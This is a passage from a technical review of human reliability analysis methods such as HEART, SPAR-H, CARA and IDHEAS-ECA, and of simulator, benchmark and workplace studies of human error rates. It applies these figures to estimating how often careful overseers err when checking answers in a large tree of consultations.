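| Each unnecessary extra team member | 1.03 | 1.2 |
| Each 24 hours of lost sleep | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Each ten years of age, for recall, recognition and detection | 1.02 | 1.16 |

They also added two conditions, distraction and time of day. Distraction multiplies error rates by up to 4, which surprised them because they thought a major disruption might raise error rates by several orders of magnitude. Time of day has a multiplier of 2.4, with people most reliable at about four in the afternoon and least reliable at about three in the morning.

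The amount of evidence varies a lot between figures. About 15 papers support the figure for age. For extra team members, Bell and Williams found one new study, in which candidates were 1.29 times as likely to fail a driving test when a second candidate was in the car. The review wasn't an independent check, because Williams's own company paid for part of the work. Britain's Health and Safety Executive paid for the rest.

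A separate search for evidence on the task types covered about 35,000 papers and produced 175 usable sources. These sources supported most of the base rates but left important gaps at the highest and lowest probabilities. Good data on the lowest probabilities would matter most for a large tree of consultations.

Even so, HEART is based on more data than most other methods. *A Bayesian model to treat within-category and crew-to-crew variability* (Greco, Podofillini and Dang, 2020) says that HEART's values and uncertainty bounds come from pooled results, while the bounds in other methods come mainly from expert judgement. HEART's central values are geometric means, which are usually lower than ordinary averages. If one study reports an error rate of 0.001 and another reports 0.1, their geometric mean is 0.01 but their average is about 0.05. Like THERP's medians, HEART's base rates may therefore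 be too low to use directly for ε. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists scarce data and reliance on expert judgement among the field's persistent limitations.

### Better at comparing than measuring

One objection to HEART is that it compares situations well but doesn't give accurate probabilities. Comparisons are safer because errors in the base rate cancel out. If the base rate in the cooling example should be 0.01 instead of 0.003, the HEP should be 0.13 instead of 0.039, but the operator's lack of practice still makes an error 2.6 times as likely.

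HEART's supporters mostly accept this. Bell and Williams say that any doubts concern the size of the effects, not whether the conditions matter or how they rank. The HEART interviewee said that precise numbers matter less than finding the most influential factors. That is reasonable for someone redesigning a control room, but someone who wants to know whether a tree of a million consultations will contain a failure needs the absolute rate.

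Nespoli and Ditali, in *Human Error Probability Estimation for Process Risk Assessment*, show how far absolute estimates can differ. They applied THERP and HEART to the same emergency in a processing plant. A valve sticks open, liquid pours into a drum, and the operator should close another valve before the first critical alarm. The two methods gave these probabilities that the operator fails to do so:

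| Time available | THERP | HEART |
|---|---|---|
| 50 minutes | 0.0005 | 0.07 |
| 30 minutes | 0.001 | 0.07 |
| 10 minutes | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 5 minutes | 0.5 | 0.77 |
| Under 1 minute | 1 | 0.77 |

Nespoli and Ditali call the results from the two methods substantially in agreement, which is fair for the short times. With 50 minutes available, however, the estimates differ by a factor of 140, partly because HEART does not lower its estimate when there is plenty of time, and partly because the THERP figures include help from more of the crew. HEART's maximum multipliers also keep the estimate below 1 even when the operator has almost no time to act.

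They attribute the differences to the analyst's judgement and recommend using the THERP figures. *Development of a Repeatable and Objective Decision Model* (Compare and Zio, 2023) proposes a model to reduce this dependence on the analyst. The model, partly based on AI techniques, would give HEART estimates for oil and gas wells in a structured, repeatable way.

### SPAR-H: two base rates and eight factors

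Idaho National Laboratory and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) developed the first version of SPAR-H in 1994. *The SPAR-H Human Reliability Analysis Method* (Gertman, Blackman and colleagues, 2005) describes the current version, which NRC analysts use in their regulatory work.

SPAR-H has only two types of task, *diagnosis*, with a base rate of 0.01, and *action*, with a base rate of 0.001. Whaley and colleagues explain that diagnosis covers all mental work, from making sense of a confusing situation to simply deciding to act. Action is the physical part, such as pressing a button or turning a dial. Most jobs involve both, so analysts calculate the two probabilities separately and add them, subtracting their product if the total comes close to 1.

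The analyst then rates eight performance shaping factors. Each has a normal level with a multiplier of 1, and the table shows the other levels. Where diagnosis and action have different multipliers, the one for diagnosis comes first.

| Factor | Worse than normal | Better than normal |
|---|---|---|
| Available time | Barely adequate 10; inadequate, certain failure | Extra 0.1; expansive 0.01 |
| Stress | High 2; extreme 5 | None |
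| Complexity | Moderate 2; high 5 | Obvious diagnosis 0.1 |
| Experience and training | Low 10 or 3 | High 0.5 |
| Procedures | Poor 5; incomplete 20; unavailable 50 | Diagnostic procedures 0.5 (diagnosis only) |
| Equipment and displays | Poor 10; missing or misleading 50 | Good 0.5 |
| Fitness for duty | Degraded 5; unfit, certain failure | None |
| Work processes | Poor 2 or 5 | Good 0.8 or 0.5 |

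Unlike HEART, SPAR-H lets good conditions lower the estimate below the base rate. With expansive time and everything else normal, the probability of a wrong diagnosis falls from 0.01 to 0.0001. This matters for a careful overseer because the argument for a low ε depends mainly on good conditions.

Boring and Blackman (2007), in *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers*, trace the sources of these numbers. The base rate for diagnosis is THERP's value for a control-room crew with 30 minutes to diagnose a problem. The base rate for action matches the Reactor Safety Study's estimate for operating the wrong switch, along with several similar entries in THERP. The multipliers for time also follow THERP, but most of the other multipliers below 1 come from expert judgement, with no direct link to data.

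Some of SPAR-H's values are only loosely based on THERP. THERP has no general measure of complexity, so SPAR-H uses its error rates for responding to several alarms at once. Three alarms count as normal, four as moderately complex and six as highly complex. The multiplier of 5 for a highly complex task therefore reflects how much more often people err with six alarms than with three, which may have little to do with how hard it is to judge an argument. For a diagnosis under extreme stress, SPAR-H gives 0.05, a fifth of THERP's value. Between 1995 and 2005, SPAR-H's multiplier for having no procedure rose from 10 to 50.

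### Keeping the result below 1

Several bad factors can push a SPAR-H estimate above 1. Suppose a crew has barely adequate time (10), a highly complex problem (5) and poor procedures (5). The multipliers come to 250, which gives a diagnosis error probability of 2.5. Whaley and colleagues correct this with

HEP = (base × M) ÷ (base × (M − 1) + 1)

where M is the product of the multipliers. The corrected HEP is 2.5 ÷ 3.49, or 0.72.

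This is the same as multiplying the odds of an error instead of its probability. A base rate of 0.01 means odds of 1 to 99. Multiplying those odds by 250 gives 250 to 99, or a probability of 250 ÷ 349, which is 0.72 again. Odds can grow without limit while the probability stays below 1.

If analysts use the correction only when the first answer exceeds 1, adding stress can lower the estimated error rate. Barely adequate time and poor displays multiply the diagnosis error rate by 100, giving 1. High stress doubles this to 2, which the correction reduces to 0.67. Applying the correction whenever several factors are bad avoids the problem, because the first case then comes to 0.50.

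SPAR-H also has no equivalent of HEART's proportions. In the cooling example, if the analyst rates time and experience as normal, diagnosis and action together give an HEP of 0.011. If the time for diagnosis is barely adequate, the total rises to 0.10. If the analyst also rates the operator's experience as low, the total is about 0.50 after the correction. HEART's 0.039 lies between the first two values.

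Whaley and colleagues warn against counting one problem twice. A complex task takes longer, so an analyst may raise the error probability for both complexity and lack of time. They advise counting only the main difficulty, unless each would be a problem by itself.

### From reactors to air traffic control

NARA (Nuclear Action Reliability Assessment) keeps HEART's formula but uses task types and conditions chosen for nuclear plants. Its developers reduced HEART's 38 conditions to 18, and about 30 British assessors agreed that the others were only of academic interest. The developers spent a couple of years trying to include conditions that improve performance, but found no consistent effect. They called this the John Wayne effect, because an assessor can't assume that John Wayne will be on shift. They gave up on crediting good conditions, which SPAR-H's developers quantified using expert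 judgement.

*CARA* (Controller Action Reliability Assessment) again uses HEART's formula, with new task types for air traffic control. Kirwan and Gibson (2007) explain that controllers' work differs greatly from work in a nuclear plant or on a railway, so error rates from those industries may not apply. Air traffic control had almost no error probabilities of its own, partly because controllers are so good at recovering from errors. In the table, a conflict means that two aircraft are on course to come too close together.

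| Task | Base HEP | Uncertainty bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Responding to a unique, trusted alarm with sound and a visual signal | 0.0004 | None given |
| Speaking an instruction (verbal slips) | 0.002 | 0.001–0.003 |
| Managing routine traffic | 0.003 | Provisional value |
| Searching a radar display that has some confusable information | 0.005 | 0.002–0.02 |
| Identifying a routine conflict | 0.01 | Provisional value |
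| Solving a conflict of some complexity | 0.01 | Provisional value |
| Responding to a visual change in a display | 0.13 | 0.05–0.3 |
| Solving a complex conflict under time pressure | 0.19 | 0.09–0.39 |
| Noticing an unexpected change on the radar display | 0.3 | 0.2–0.5 |

Gibson and Kirwan took most of the values from experiments and simulations, averaging them where there were enough. But the values for two tasks central to a controller's job, identifying and solving ordinary conflicts, were provisional because they needed more data.

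In this method, people are far more likely to miss a problem they have to notice themselves than one they are told about. A controller has a 0.3 chance of missing an unexpected change on the radar display, which is 750 times the chance of failing to respond to a trusted alarm. An overseer checking a subanswer usually has no alarm and must notice that something is wrong.

CARA lists 22 conditions, although a few, such as trust in the system and bad weather, had no multiplier yet. The largest multiplier is 24, for having to unlearn one technique and apply an opposite one. Gibson and Kirwan based the multipliers on those in existing methods, including HEART and SPAR-H. SPAR-H's developers had themselves taken values from THERP and HEART. Agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks because they share many numbers.

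Gibson and Kirwan tried CARA on three safety cases, which are documented arguments that a system is safe enough to use. In the first, for an aircraft landing guidance system, earlier analysts had used only two of HEART's task types. The CARA analysis used six, which fitted the work better, so the analysts had to adjust for fewer conditions. Most of the estimates were within a factor of ten of HEART's, but Gibson and Kirwan say this doesn't show whether either method is reliable. In the other cases, CARA replaced analysts' judgement-based estimates, raising some and lowering others. It also drew attention to display design, for example by showing how much a dedicated alarm could help.

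### IDHEAS-ECA: starting from ways to fail

IDHEAS-ECA is a newer method from the NRC, which published it in 2022. HEART's base rates depend on the type of task, but an IDHEAS-ECA analyst begins with the mental functions that the task requires. The NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* lists five:

- *Detection* is noticing cues or gathering information.
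- *Understanding* is making sense of that information.
- *Decisionmaking* is choosing or adapting a plan.
- *Action execution* is carrying out the plan.
- *Interteam coordination* is working with other teams.

The failure of any of these is a *cognitive failure mode*. The analyst identifies the critical tasks, those that must succeed for the whole action to succeed, and estimates the probability of each failure mode that applies to them.

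Three factors set the base rate, namely how familiar the situation is, how complex the task is, and whether the necessary information is available and reliable. Another 17, such as fatigue, interruptions and poor training, modify it. For each failure mode, the formula is

HEP = [1 − (1 − b₁)(1 − b₂)…] × [1 + (w₁ − 1) + (w₂ − 1) + …] ÷ R

where each b is a base probability, each w is the weight of a modifying factor, and R gives credit for chances to recover from the error.

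In an example with invented numbers, an operator has to understand a fault. Incomplete information gives a base error probability of 0.01, and the unfamiliar situation gives another of 0.02. Together these give 1 − 0.99 × 0.98, or 0.030. Interruptions have a weight of 2 and fatigue a weight of 1.5, so the modifying factor is 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5. With no chance of recovery, the probability that the operator fails to understand the fault is about 0.075. HEART would multiply the two weights, giving a factor of 3.

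The analyst does the same for the other failure modes. If the only other one is carrying out the action wrongly, with a probability of 0.005, the combined probability of the two is 0.079. The analyst separately estimates the probability that the operator understands and does everything correctly but too late, by comparing how long the action might take with how much time might be available. If that probability is 0.05, the overall HEP is 1 − (1 − 0.079)(1 − 0.05), or about 0.125.

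Adding the modifiers makes extreme results less likely but doesn't prevent them. When Baweja and colleagues simulated the formula, between about 1 percent and nearly 50 percent of scenarios produced an error probability above 1, depending on the failure mode. They also found no other method that separates base factors from modifying factors in this way. The existing evidence neither supported the distinction nor ruled it out.

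### Thinking and doing

The four main methods differ in how they separate mental work from physical work:

| Method | Thinking | Doing |
|---|---|---|
| HEART | No separate category, but a complex task that needs comprehension has a base rate of 0.16 | No separate category, but routine practised tasks have base rates of 0.0004 to 0.02 |
| SPAR-H | Diagnosis, including any decision to act: 0.01 | Action: 0.001 |
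| CARA | Checking, monitoring, planning and solving conflicts: 0.0004 to 0.3 | Slips when speaking or pressing a control: 0.002 |
| IDHEAS-ECA | Detection, understanding and decisionmaking | Action execution, with coordination between teams separate |

In SPAR-H, an overseer who types the wrong digit in an answer makes an error of action, while one who misreads the question, trusts a bad subanswer or accepts a weak argument makes an error of diagnosis. An analyst who used a rate for physical actions would therefore probably underestimate ε by a factor of ten or more.

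The base rates for thinking also vary widely. An overseer's work could reasonably count as a complex task in HEART, with a base rate of 0.16, or as an ordinary diagnosis in SPAR-H, with a base rate of 0.01. The choice of method alone can change the starting estimate sixteenfold.

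## Simulator and benchmark tests of the predictions

Analysts estimating human error may disagree about the same task, or they may agree and all be wrong. NRC's *Evaluation of Human Reliability Analysis Methods Against Good Practices* (2006) lists inconsistent practitioners and conflicting assumptions between methods as two frequent criticisms. Since the 1980s, researchers have tested for disagreement by giving several teams the same task, and for accuracy by comparing estimates with counted errors. The estimates are often within a factor of ten of the counted rate for fairly common errors, but often much too low for situations that mislead most people. Estimates for rare errors are almost impossible to test.

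### Fifteen teams and one feedwater system

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre at Ispra, in Italy, organised the first large comparison of human reliability methods. Fifteen teams from eleven countries took part, according to *Survey of methods used to assess human reliability* (Poucet, 1988). *Issues in Benchmarking Human Reliability Analysis Methods* (Boring, Hendrickson and colleagues, 2008) reviews this exercise and several later ones.

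The teams studied the system that feeds water to the steam generators of a German reactor. Their first job was to estimate errors in routine testing and maintenance. Every team received the same procedures, descriptions of the control panels and a video of the work. The organisers then removed one source of disagreement at a time:

- In the first phase, each team used its own methods. The teams divided the job so differently that nobody could compare their results.
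- In the second, the organisers chose two errors for everyone to estimate, such as leaving venting valves open after a test. They asked for estimates from THERP and from SLIM, a method in which judges rate the conditions of a task and convert the ratings into a probability. The estimates still varied widely.
- In the third, the organisers supplied the whole analysis of one error except the final number. The spread narrowed, but considerable differences remained. Teams sometimes used different THERP tables, and often chose different entries from the same table.

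THERP and SLIM gave similar estimates, but this was partly because some teams had used THERP values to calibrate SLIM. In a second task, the teams analysed how a crew would diagnose a loss of offsite power, and their estimates again differed considerably.

The exercise couldn't identify the most accurate team because nobody had counted real errors on these tasks. Even close agreement between the teams wouldn't have shown that their estimates were accurate. In *Generating Human Reliability Estimates Using Expert Judgment*, Comer, Seaver and colleagues (1984) obtained consistent expert estimates for 35 reactor tasks but had no actual error frequencies to check them against.

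### Estimates against counted errors

In the 1990s Barry Kirwan tested THERP, HEART and JHEDI, another method from the British nuclear industry, against known error rates. Thirty assessors, ten for each method, had two days to estimate the probabilities of 30 errors drawn from a database. All but one of the database values for these errors came from observations in plants or simulators.

Boring and colleagues report that 72 percent of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the recorded value. *Estimating the impact of label design on reducing the risk*, which applies HEART to medicine labels, reports that the least accurate assessor came this close for 60 percent of the errors and the most accurate for 87 percent.

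A factor of ten in either direction is a generous target, because someone who answered 0.01 every time would meet it for any task with a true rate between 0.001 and 0.1. The better evidence for the methods is that about 77 percent of the assessors produced estimates that correlated significantly with the recorded rates. But the assessors were poor at judging which of their own estimates were accurate. The errors they assessed came from maintenance-like work that relies on skill and rules. Kirwan left out tasks that people have to reason through without a rule, which would include much of what an overseer does.

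Two smaller tests gave similar results. Zimolong had 48 people run a simulated factory and found an error rate of 0.029. SLIM predicted 0.037, while THERP predicted 0.016 or 0.024, depending on the multiplier. Maguire used HEART to estimate aircrew error rates in landing, hovering and transit, and came within a factor of ten of rates from US Army records. Crews seldom report errors that cause no incident, so Maguire had to adjust those records, and the true rates were uncertain.

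A much larger count comes from the examinations that US reactor operators must pass to keep their licences. *A Limited Assessment of the ASEP Human Reliability Analysis Procedure* (Gore, Dukelow and colleagues, 1995) reports results for 4,071 critical tasks that individual operators performed in simulators. The operators failed 45 of them, a rate of 0.011. Examiners then applied ASEP, Swain's shorter version of THERP, to the 45 failed tasks and to 162 tasks chosen at random.

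On average, the ASEP estimates were about twice the observed rate. The low estimates had little or no bias, but the higher ones were considerably too high. That is a good result for a quick method that the examiners applied without details of each plant's displays or procedures. However, they tested only the part of ASEP that covers actions after the diagnosis. The result therefore supports using ASEP to estimate errors in carrying out a known response, but provides little evidence about its estimates of diagnosis errors.

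### Real crews at Halden

NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014) describes a more demanding test. Fourteen licensed crews worked through accident scenarios at a reactor research simulator in Halden, Norway. Thirteen teams of analysts, most of them using different methods, predicted how the crews would perform. The analysts didn't see the crews' results, and the staff who assessed the crews didn't see the predictions.

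The crews faced two kinds of accident, each with a simple and a complicated version. In one, a tube broke inside a steam generator and the crew had to find and isolate the leak. The complicated version removed the radiation readings that normally reveal it. In the other, the plant lost its feedwater, and the crew had to start "bleed and feed", an emergency way of cooling the reactor, before the steam generators ran dry. In the complicated version, two of the three level gauges read too high.

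| Task | Crews that failed, simple version | Crews that failed, complicated version |
|---|---|---|
| Find and isolate the leaking steam generator | 1 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Cool the reactor quickly | 1 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Lower the reactor pressure quickly | 1 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| Start bleed and feed in time | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Bad information made the first and last tasks far harder, although the crews were just as well trained. Most of the failures also depended on the time limit. For example, every crew eventually isolated the leaking generator. In another test, crews had five minutes to notice that a relief valve was still leaking after they had closed it. All seven crews failed, but the clearer signs of a leak appeared only after the five minutes. With a longer limit, the same behaviour could have produced a much lower HEP.

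Counting successes can also mislead. Three crews started bleed and feed in time despite the faulty gauges, but only one had worked out that the gauges were wrong. The other two had unintentionally raised the reactor pressure, which met a separate condition for starting it. Of the seven crews that failed, five never noticed the problem. The other two suspected it but kept trying to restore the normal water supply, and in one of these crews the supervisor disagreed with the operators who had spotted it.

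Even without the highest and lowest estimates, the analysts' predictions for a single task differed by up to a factor of 100 in the tube accident and by a factor of ten or slightly more in the feedwater accident. No method was consistently high or low, but many were too low for the hardest tasks.

ASEP's estimates erred in both directions. The team using it put the probability of missing the leaking relief valve at 0.025, but all seven crews missed it. The team had assumed that a crew following the right emergency procedure had already made the diagnosis. For the feedwater accident, the team estimated a 0.312 probability that a crew that started bleed and feed too late to save the steam generators would also be too late to save the reactor core. All seven crews in that position started it in time to save the core. ASEP's estimates are therefore not a safe upper limit, despite its reputation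 for pessimism.

The last result also bears on dependence. Most teams used THERP's equations and so expected one failure to make the next much more likely, but all seven crews recovered. They had about 25 more minutes, and the faulty gauges became easier to spot once their readings had turned into flat lines. This is the opposite of what Yang and Park found with student operators, though seven crews are too few to settle the question. All seven would succeed about a third of the time under THERP's moderate dependence (a failure probability of about 0.145), but less than 1 percent of the time under high dependence (0.5).

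### Two teams using the same method

At Halden, nearly every method had only one team, so nobody could tell a poor method from a poor application of it. A second study, reported in *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2014), used a US plant's training simulator. Two teams applied each of four methods, and a ninth team used a hybrid. The analysts could visit the plant and interview its trainers, which analysts could not do for Halden.

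Only four crews took part. All four failed the hardest task, and three failed the next hardest. No crew failed the other two, although only three crews attempted the easiest.

For most tasks, the estimates of two teams using the same method differed by about a factor of ten or less. SPAR-H gave less consistent results than the other three methods. Liao and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to decisions that the methods leave to the analyst, such as how finely to divide a task, how long each step takes, how severe a condition is and whether to count on recovery. Some of the analysts had taken part in the Halden study, so the teams may have improved with practice.

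Many teams again underestimated the difficulty of the hardest task. Some hadn't understood how the accident would develop, and others drew the wrong conclusions from their interviews with plant staff.

Suppose one question in 100 misleads half of all overseers, and the rest have an error rate of 0.001. The true ε is then 0.006. An analyst who has the correct rate for the other questions but gives the misleading ones a rate of 0.025, as the ASEP team did for the relief valve, would calculate an ε of 0.0012, about a fifth of the true value.

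Every team ranked the same task easiest, but their error probabilities for it varied widely, and a couple were far below the rest. Three successful runs can't show which estimate is right. Liao and colleagues suggest that the field has no agreed error rate for generally good conditions. A careful overseer would be working in those conditions.

### How many runs a test needs

The chance that N test runs show no errors is (1 − ε)^N, the same formula that gives the chance that a whole tree succeeds. The table gives this chance for 14 runs, as at Halden, for 300 runs, and for 4,071 runs, the number of tasks in the licensing examinations.

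| True error rate | No errors in 14 runs | No errors in 300 runs | No errors in 4,071 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 23% | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 1 in 100 | 87% | 5% | practically 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98.6% | 74% | 1.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.9% | 97% | 67% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.99% | 99.7% | 96% |

With a few hundred runs, researchers can check an HEP between 0.01 and 0.1, because they will usually see several errors. They will usually see none whether the true rate is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000, so the test can't distinguish those two rates.

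When none of 14 crews failed in the Halden tests, the NRC calculated 90 percent bounds of 0.0001 and 0.13 for the error rate, so two analysts' estimates could differ by a factor of a thousand and both be consistent with the data. When seven of ten crews failed, the upper bound was only about twice the lower one. Simulators therefore give the most precise results for tasks that people often fail.

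Boring and colleagues doubt that even 1,000 simulator runs could properly test a predicted error rate of 1 in 1,000, and few laboratories could afford that many. Researchers can make errors more common by combining several adverse conditions in one scenario, but then they measure the error rate only under those conditions. To estimate the rate in ordinary work from that result, they need an HRA method's multipliers, which are part of what the test was supposed to check.

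Consultations would be easier to repeat than reactor accidents. To expect ten errors at a rate of 1 in 100,000, researchers would need a million consultations. At fifteen minutes each, that is 125 years of work for one person, or a year for 125 people. The tree described earlier would probably contain no failures at a rate of about 1 in 10 million, and the same test at that rate would take one person 12,500 years. The researchers would also need an answer key that covers every question and contains fewer errors than the overseers make.

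### Recording errors during routine training

Reactor crews train in simulators throughout their careers, so the easiest way to get more data is to record sessions that would happen anyway. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission developed SACADA (Scenario Authoring, Characterization, and Debriefing Application) with the operator of the South Texas Project nuclear plant. Instructors divide a scenario into small elements, each with an expected response, and note what might make each one difficult, such as an unclear signal or a heavy workload. After the session, the instructors and crew record how well the crew handled each element and what went wrong.

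The Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute developed HuREX (Human Reliability data Extraction), which follows the written procedure more closely. Analysts review records of simulator sessions and note whether the operators omitted an instruction or carried it out wrongly. They also count the opportunities for each kind of error, because an error rate needs that count as its denominator. Much of the older data lacks it.

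Both programmes get many observations from each session. If a session has 50 instructions, 300 sessions give 15,000 opportunities. At a true rate of 1 in 10,000 per instruction, the analysts should expect about 1.5 errors, compared with 0.03 if they scored each session as pass or fail.

But the extra observations are of small steps, and analysts can pool them only if the steps are similar enough to share an error rate. Gore and colleagues had planned to calculate separate error rates for different kinds of task in the licensing examinations, but 45 failures were too few to divide among the categories. Pooling also doesn't make the observations independent. A crew that misunderstands an accident may get the next ten instructions wrong, and all ten errors would come from the same misunderstanding.

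### Crews who expect an accident

A crew in a simulator knows that something is about to go wrong. In real operation, hours or months may pass without an emergency, so the crew may be slower to notice one or to believe it. Operators taking an examination also have a strong reason to follow the procedures closely, because their licences depend on the result. For both reasons, error rates in simulators could be lower than in real emergencies.

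They could also be too high. The Halden crews worked without one of their usual members, so another operator had to take over that person's tasks as well as watch the water levels. Experimenters also choose difficult accidents because easy ones produce no errors to study.

Existing data can't show which effect is larger. Liao and colleagues found similar crew performance in the US and Halden studies, which suggests that results carry over from one simulator to another. This doesn't show that results carry over to real accidents, which Gore and colleagues left outside the scope of their work.

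An experiment on overseers would have the same difficulty. Overseers who know that a researcher will mark every answer may check more carefully than they would after hundreds of consultations in an ordinary month. Researchers could reduce this difference by mixing test questions into normal work, as long as the overseers couldn't tell which questions were tests.

### Ranking tasks instead of measuring them

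Defenders of the other methods, like HEART's supporters, can accept most of these criticisms and still argue that the estimates help rank tasks and find weak points.

Several of the tests support this. Most methods in the US study ranked the tasks correctly, apart from some confusion between the two hardest. Most of Kirwan's assessors gave higher probabilities to the more common errors. Gore and colleagues found a positive correlation between the ASEP estimates and the true failure probabilities, and could reject the possibility that the two were unrelated.

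The Halden results are less favourable. Taken together, the teams' estimates mostly followed the observed order of difficulty, but many individual teams got the order wrong, especially in the tube accident. Some teams gave nearly the same probability to tasks of very different difficulty. Others predicted many of the problems the crews later had but did not raise their estimates to match. In those cases, the written analysis would have been more useful to a plant manager than the probabilities.

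In Zimolong's factory, THERP and SLIM both came close to the overall error rate, but the judges' ranking of the twelve working conditions correlated only 0.38 with the actual ranking. The judges expected task load to matter most, but motivation and the amount of information had larger effects. They weren't experts in human reliability, so this is weak evidence against trained analysts, but it shows that ranking conditions isn't always easier than estimating the absolute error rate.

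A reliable ranking would help in deciding which questions in a tree of consultations should go to extra reviewers. But at Halden, analysts most often underestimated the tasks that most crews failed, so some of the questions most in need of review might not look difficult enough to get it.

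## Errors counted in operating records and at work

Errors in ordinary work are in one respect better evidence than errors in a simulator, because nobody doing the work is expecting an accident or a test. Many tasks also come up thousands of times a year. But few workplaces record both errors and opportunities for error.

*Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, by Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, combines the error counts they could find in nuclear power, aviation and other fields with laboratory results and expert estimates. Its 27 tables supply the numbers for IDHEAS-ECA, the newer NRC method described earlier. The draft dates from 2021, and the NRC published a final version in 2025, along with a handbook that includes a verification of the data.

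### Maintenance at German nuclear plants

Some of the most useful counts come from GRS, a German reactor safety organisation, whose researchers searched plant records and found more than 100 cases in which they could establish the number of errors, the number of opportunities for error and the circumstances. *Human error probabilities from operational experience of German nuclear power plants* (Preischl and Hellmich, 2016) estimates 30 error probabilities from the event reports that plants file with the authorities, adding to those in an earlier paper.

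Xing and colleagues sort many of the German results by how often workers performed the task:

| Maintenance task | Frequently performed | Rarely performed |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out a sequence of tasks | 3 in 3,067 (0.001) | 1 in 48 (0.021) |
| Operating a manual control | 1 in 1,347 (0.0007) | 1 in 13 (0.077) |
| Remembering professional knowledge during a procedure | 2 in 2,088 (0.001) | 6 in 423 (0.014) |
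| Identifying or defining the task | 1 in 888 (0.001) | 4 in 172 (0.023) |

The rare versions have error rates about 15 to 100 times as high as the common ones. Rarity explains only part of the largest difference, because the rare use of a manual control was in a long test procedure with a heavy workload.

Many of these rates depend on a single error. For one error in 1,347 attempts, a 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1 in 53,000 to 1 in 240. Preischl and Hellmich also started from reported events, so their sample would leave out any task that nobody got wrong, which makes the rates too high. Unreported errors have the opposite effect.

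Xing and colleagues warn that nobody had independently verified the entries in the draft, and some conflict with other sources. Xing and Chang's 2018 paper, cited at the start, gives an error rate of 1 in 888 for reassembling component elements. IDHEAS-DATA gives 1 in 36 for that task and 1 in 888 for identifying a familiar task.

### Pilots and air traffic controllers

In a Line Operations Safety Audit, a trained observer sits in the cockpit on ordinary airline flights and records the crew's errors, including those the crew corrects. The airline agrees not to punish anyone for what the observer sees. These audits usually find at least one error on most flights, and few of the errors have serious consequences.

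Xing and colleagues cite 686 accidents involving human error in about 125 million flights, or 5.5 per million. If most flights contain an error, errors are tens of thousands of times as common as these accidents.

One cited count for air traffic controllers is 800 operational errors in 40 million operations, or 1 in 50,000. An operational error generally means a controller let two aircraft come too close together. Another count is 290 errors in 1.4 million shifts, or about 1 in 4,800. The second rate is higher mainly because a controller handles many operations in a shift. Neither count includes mistakes that somebody corrected in time.

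Xing and colleagues estimate the pilots' error rate from accidents. They assume that an accident requires both a pilot and a controller to fail, so the accident rate is the product of their error rates. If the two rates are equal, each is about 0.002, which they round to 0.001. If the controllers' rate is instead between 0.0002 and 0.0004, the pilots' rate is between 0.013 and 0.027. Both calculations assume that the failures are independent. If one failure makes the other more likely, the individual error rates could be much lower and still produce the same number of accidents.

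Prinzo and colleagues counted errors more directly, in thousands of radio transmissions in which pilots repeated a controller's instructions. Pilots made more errors when a message contained more items. The last column below is calculated from their results, assuming that errors on different items are independent.

| Items in the message | Messages with a read-back error | Implied error rate per item |
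|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6% | 0.7% |
| 8 | 5% | 0.6% |
| 11 | 11% | 1.1% |
| 15 | 23% | 1.7% |
| 17 | 32% | 2.2% |

A longer message gives a pilot more chances to err, but that explains only part of the increase, because the error rate per item also triples. Another passage in IDHEAS-DATA gives 30 percent for a message of 12 items, which doesn't fit this table. An overseer combining ten subanswers may have a similar problem, although, unlike the pilot, she can go back over them.

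### Text, spreadsheets and prescriptions

Xing and colleagues give an error rate of 0.005 per word, or one in 200, for people working in a simple text editor. Raymond Panko, who has reviewed research on spreadsheet errors, gives a higher rate for formulas, at a few percent. At 2 percent, a spreadsheet with 100 formulas has an 87 percent chance of containing at least one error.

Patient Safety Solutions' *Double Check on Double Checks* (2019) cites studies of community pharmacies in which a second check found errors in 2.6 to 4.2 percent of cases, and about half of the errors were potentially significant. It also gives an average error rate of about 5 percent for checking. If that means checkers miss one error in twenty, about 0.1 to 0.2 percent of cases would still contain an error after the second check.

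### Is judgement less reliable than action?

The table compares rates for different types of work. The three rates marked "simulator" come from reactor operator training, because ordinary records contain few counts of diagnosis.

| Type of work | Task | Errors and opportunities | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple action | Operating a familiar manual control | 1 in 1,347 | 0.0007 |
| Simple action | Operating a circuit breaker | 1 in 490 | 0.002 |
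| Transcription | Editing text | Per word | 0.005 |
| Transcription | Reading back a five-item message | Per message | 0.036 |
| Checking | Checking an indicator when the procedure requires it (simulator) | 3 in 870 | 0.003 |
| Checking | Missing a pharmacy error | Per error present | About 0.05 |
| Judgement | Identifying a familiar maintenance task | 1 in 888 | 0.001 |
| Judgement | Diagnosis in a standard scenario (simulator) | 13 in 1,718 | 0.008 |
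| Judgement | Diagnosis in an anomalous scenario (simulator) | 8 in 69 | 0.12 |

Diagnosis in a standard scenario has about ten times the error rate of operating a familiar control. In the German records, however, workers misidentified a task about as often as they made an error in carrying out a sequence of tasks, whether the work was familiar or rare. These results can both be right, because identifying a maintenance job probably takes less thought than diagnosing a reactor fault.

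The situation can matter more than the type of work. Operators were 15 times as likely to get a diagnosis wrong in an anomalous scenario as in a standard one. In scenarios labelled novel, they made only 7 errors in 800 diagnoses, almost the same rate as in standard ones, so novelty alone doesn't seem to explain the difference.

Xing and colleagues also estimate the lowest error rate that people can achieve under ideal conditions. They put it at 1 in 10,000 for detecting information or carrying out an action, and at 1 in 1,000 for understanding a situation, making a decision or coordinating with another team. These estimates support a tenfold difference between judgement and action. However, they had only a few data points for decisions, because experimenters seldom repeat the same decision often enough to measure an error rate, and operating records seldom separate bad decisions from other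 errors.

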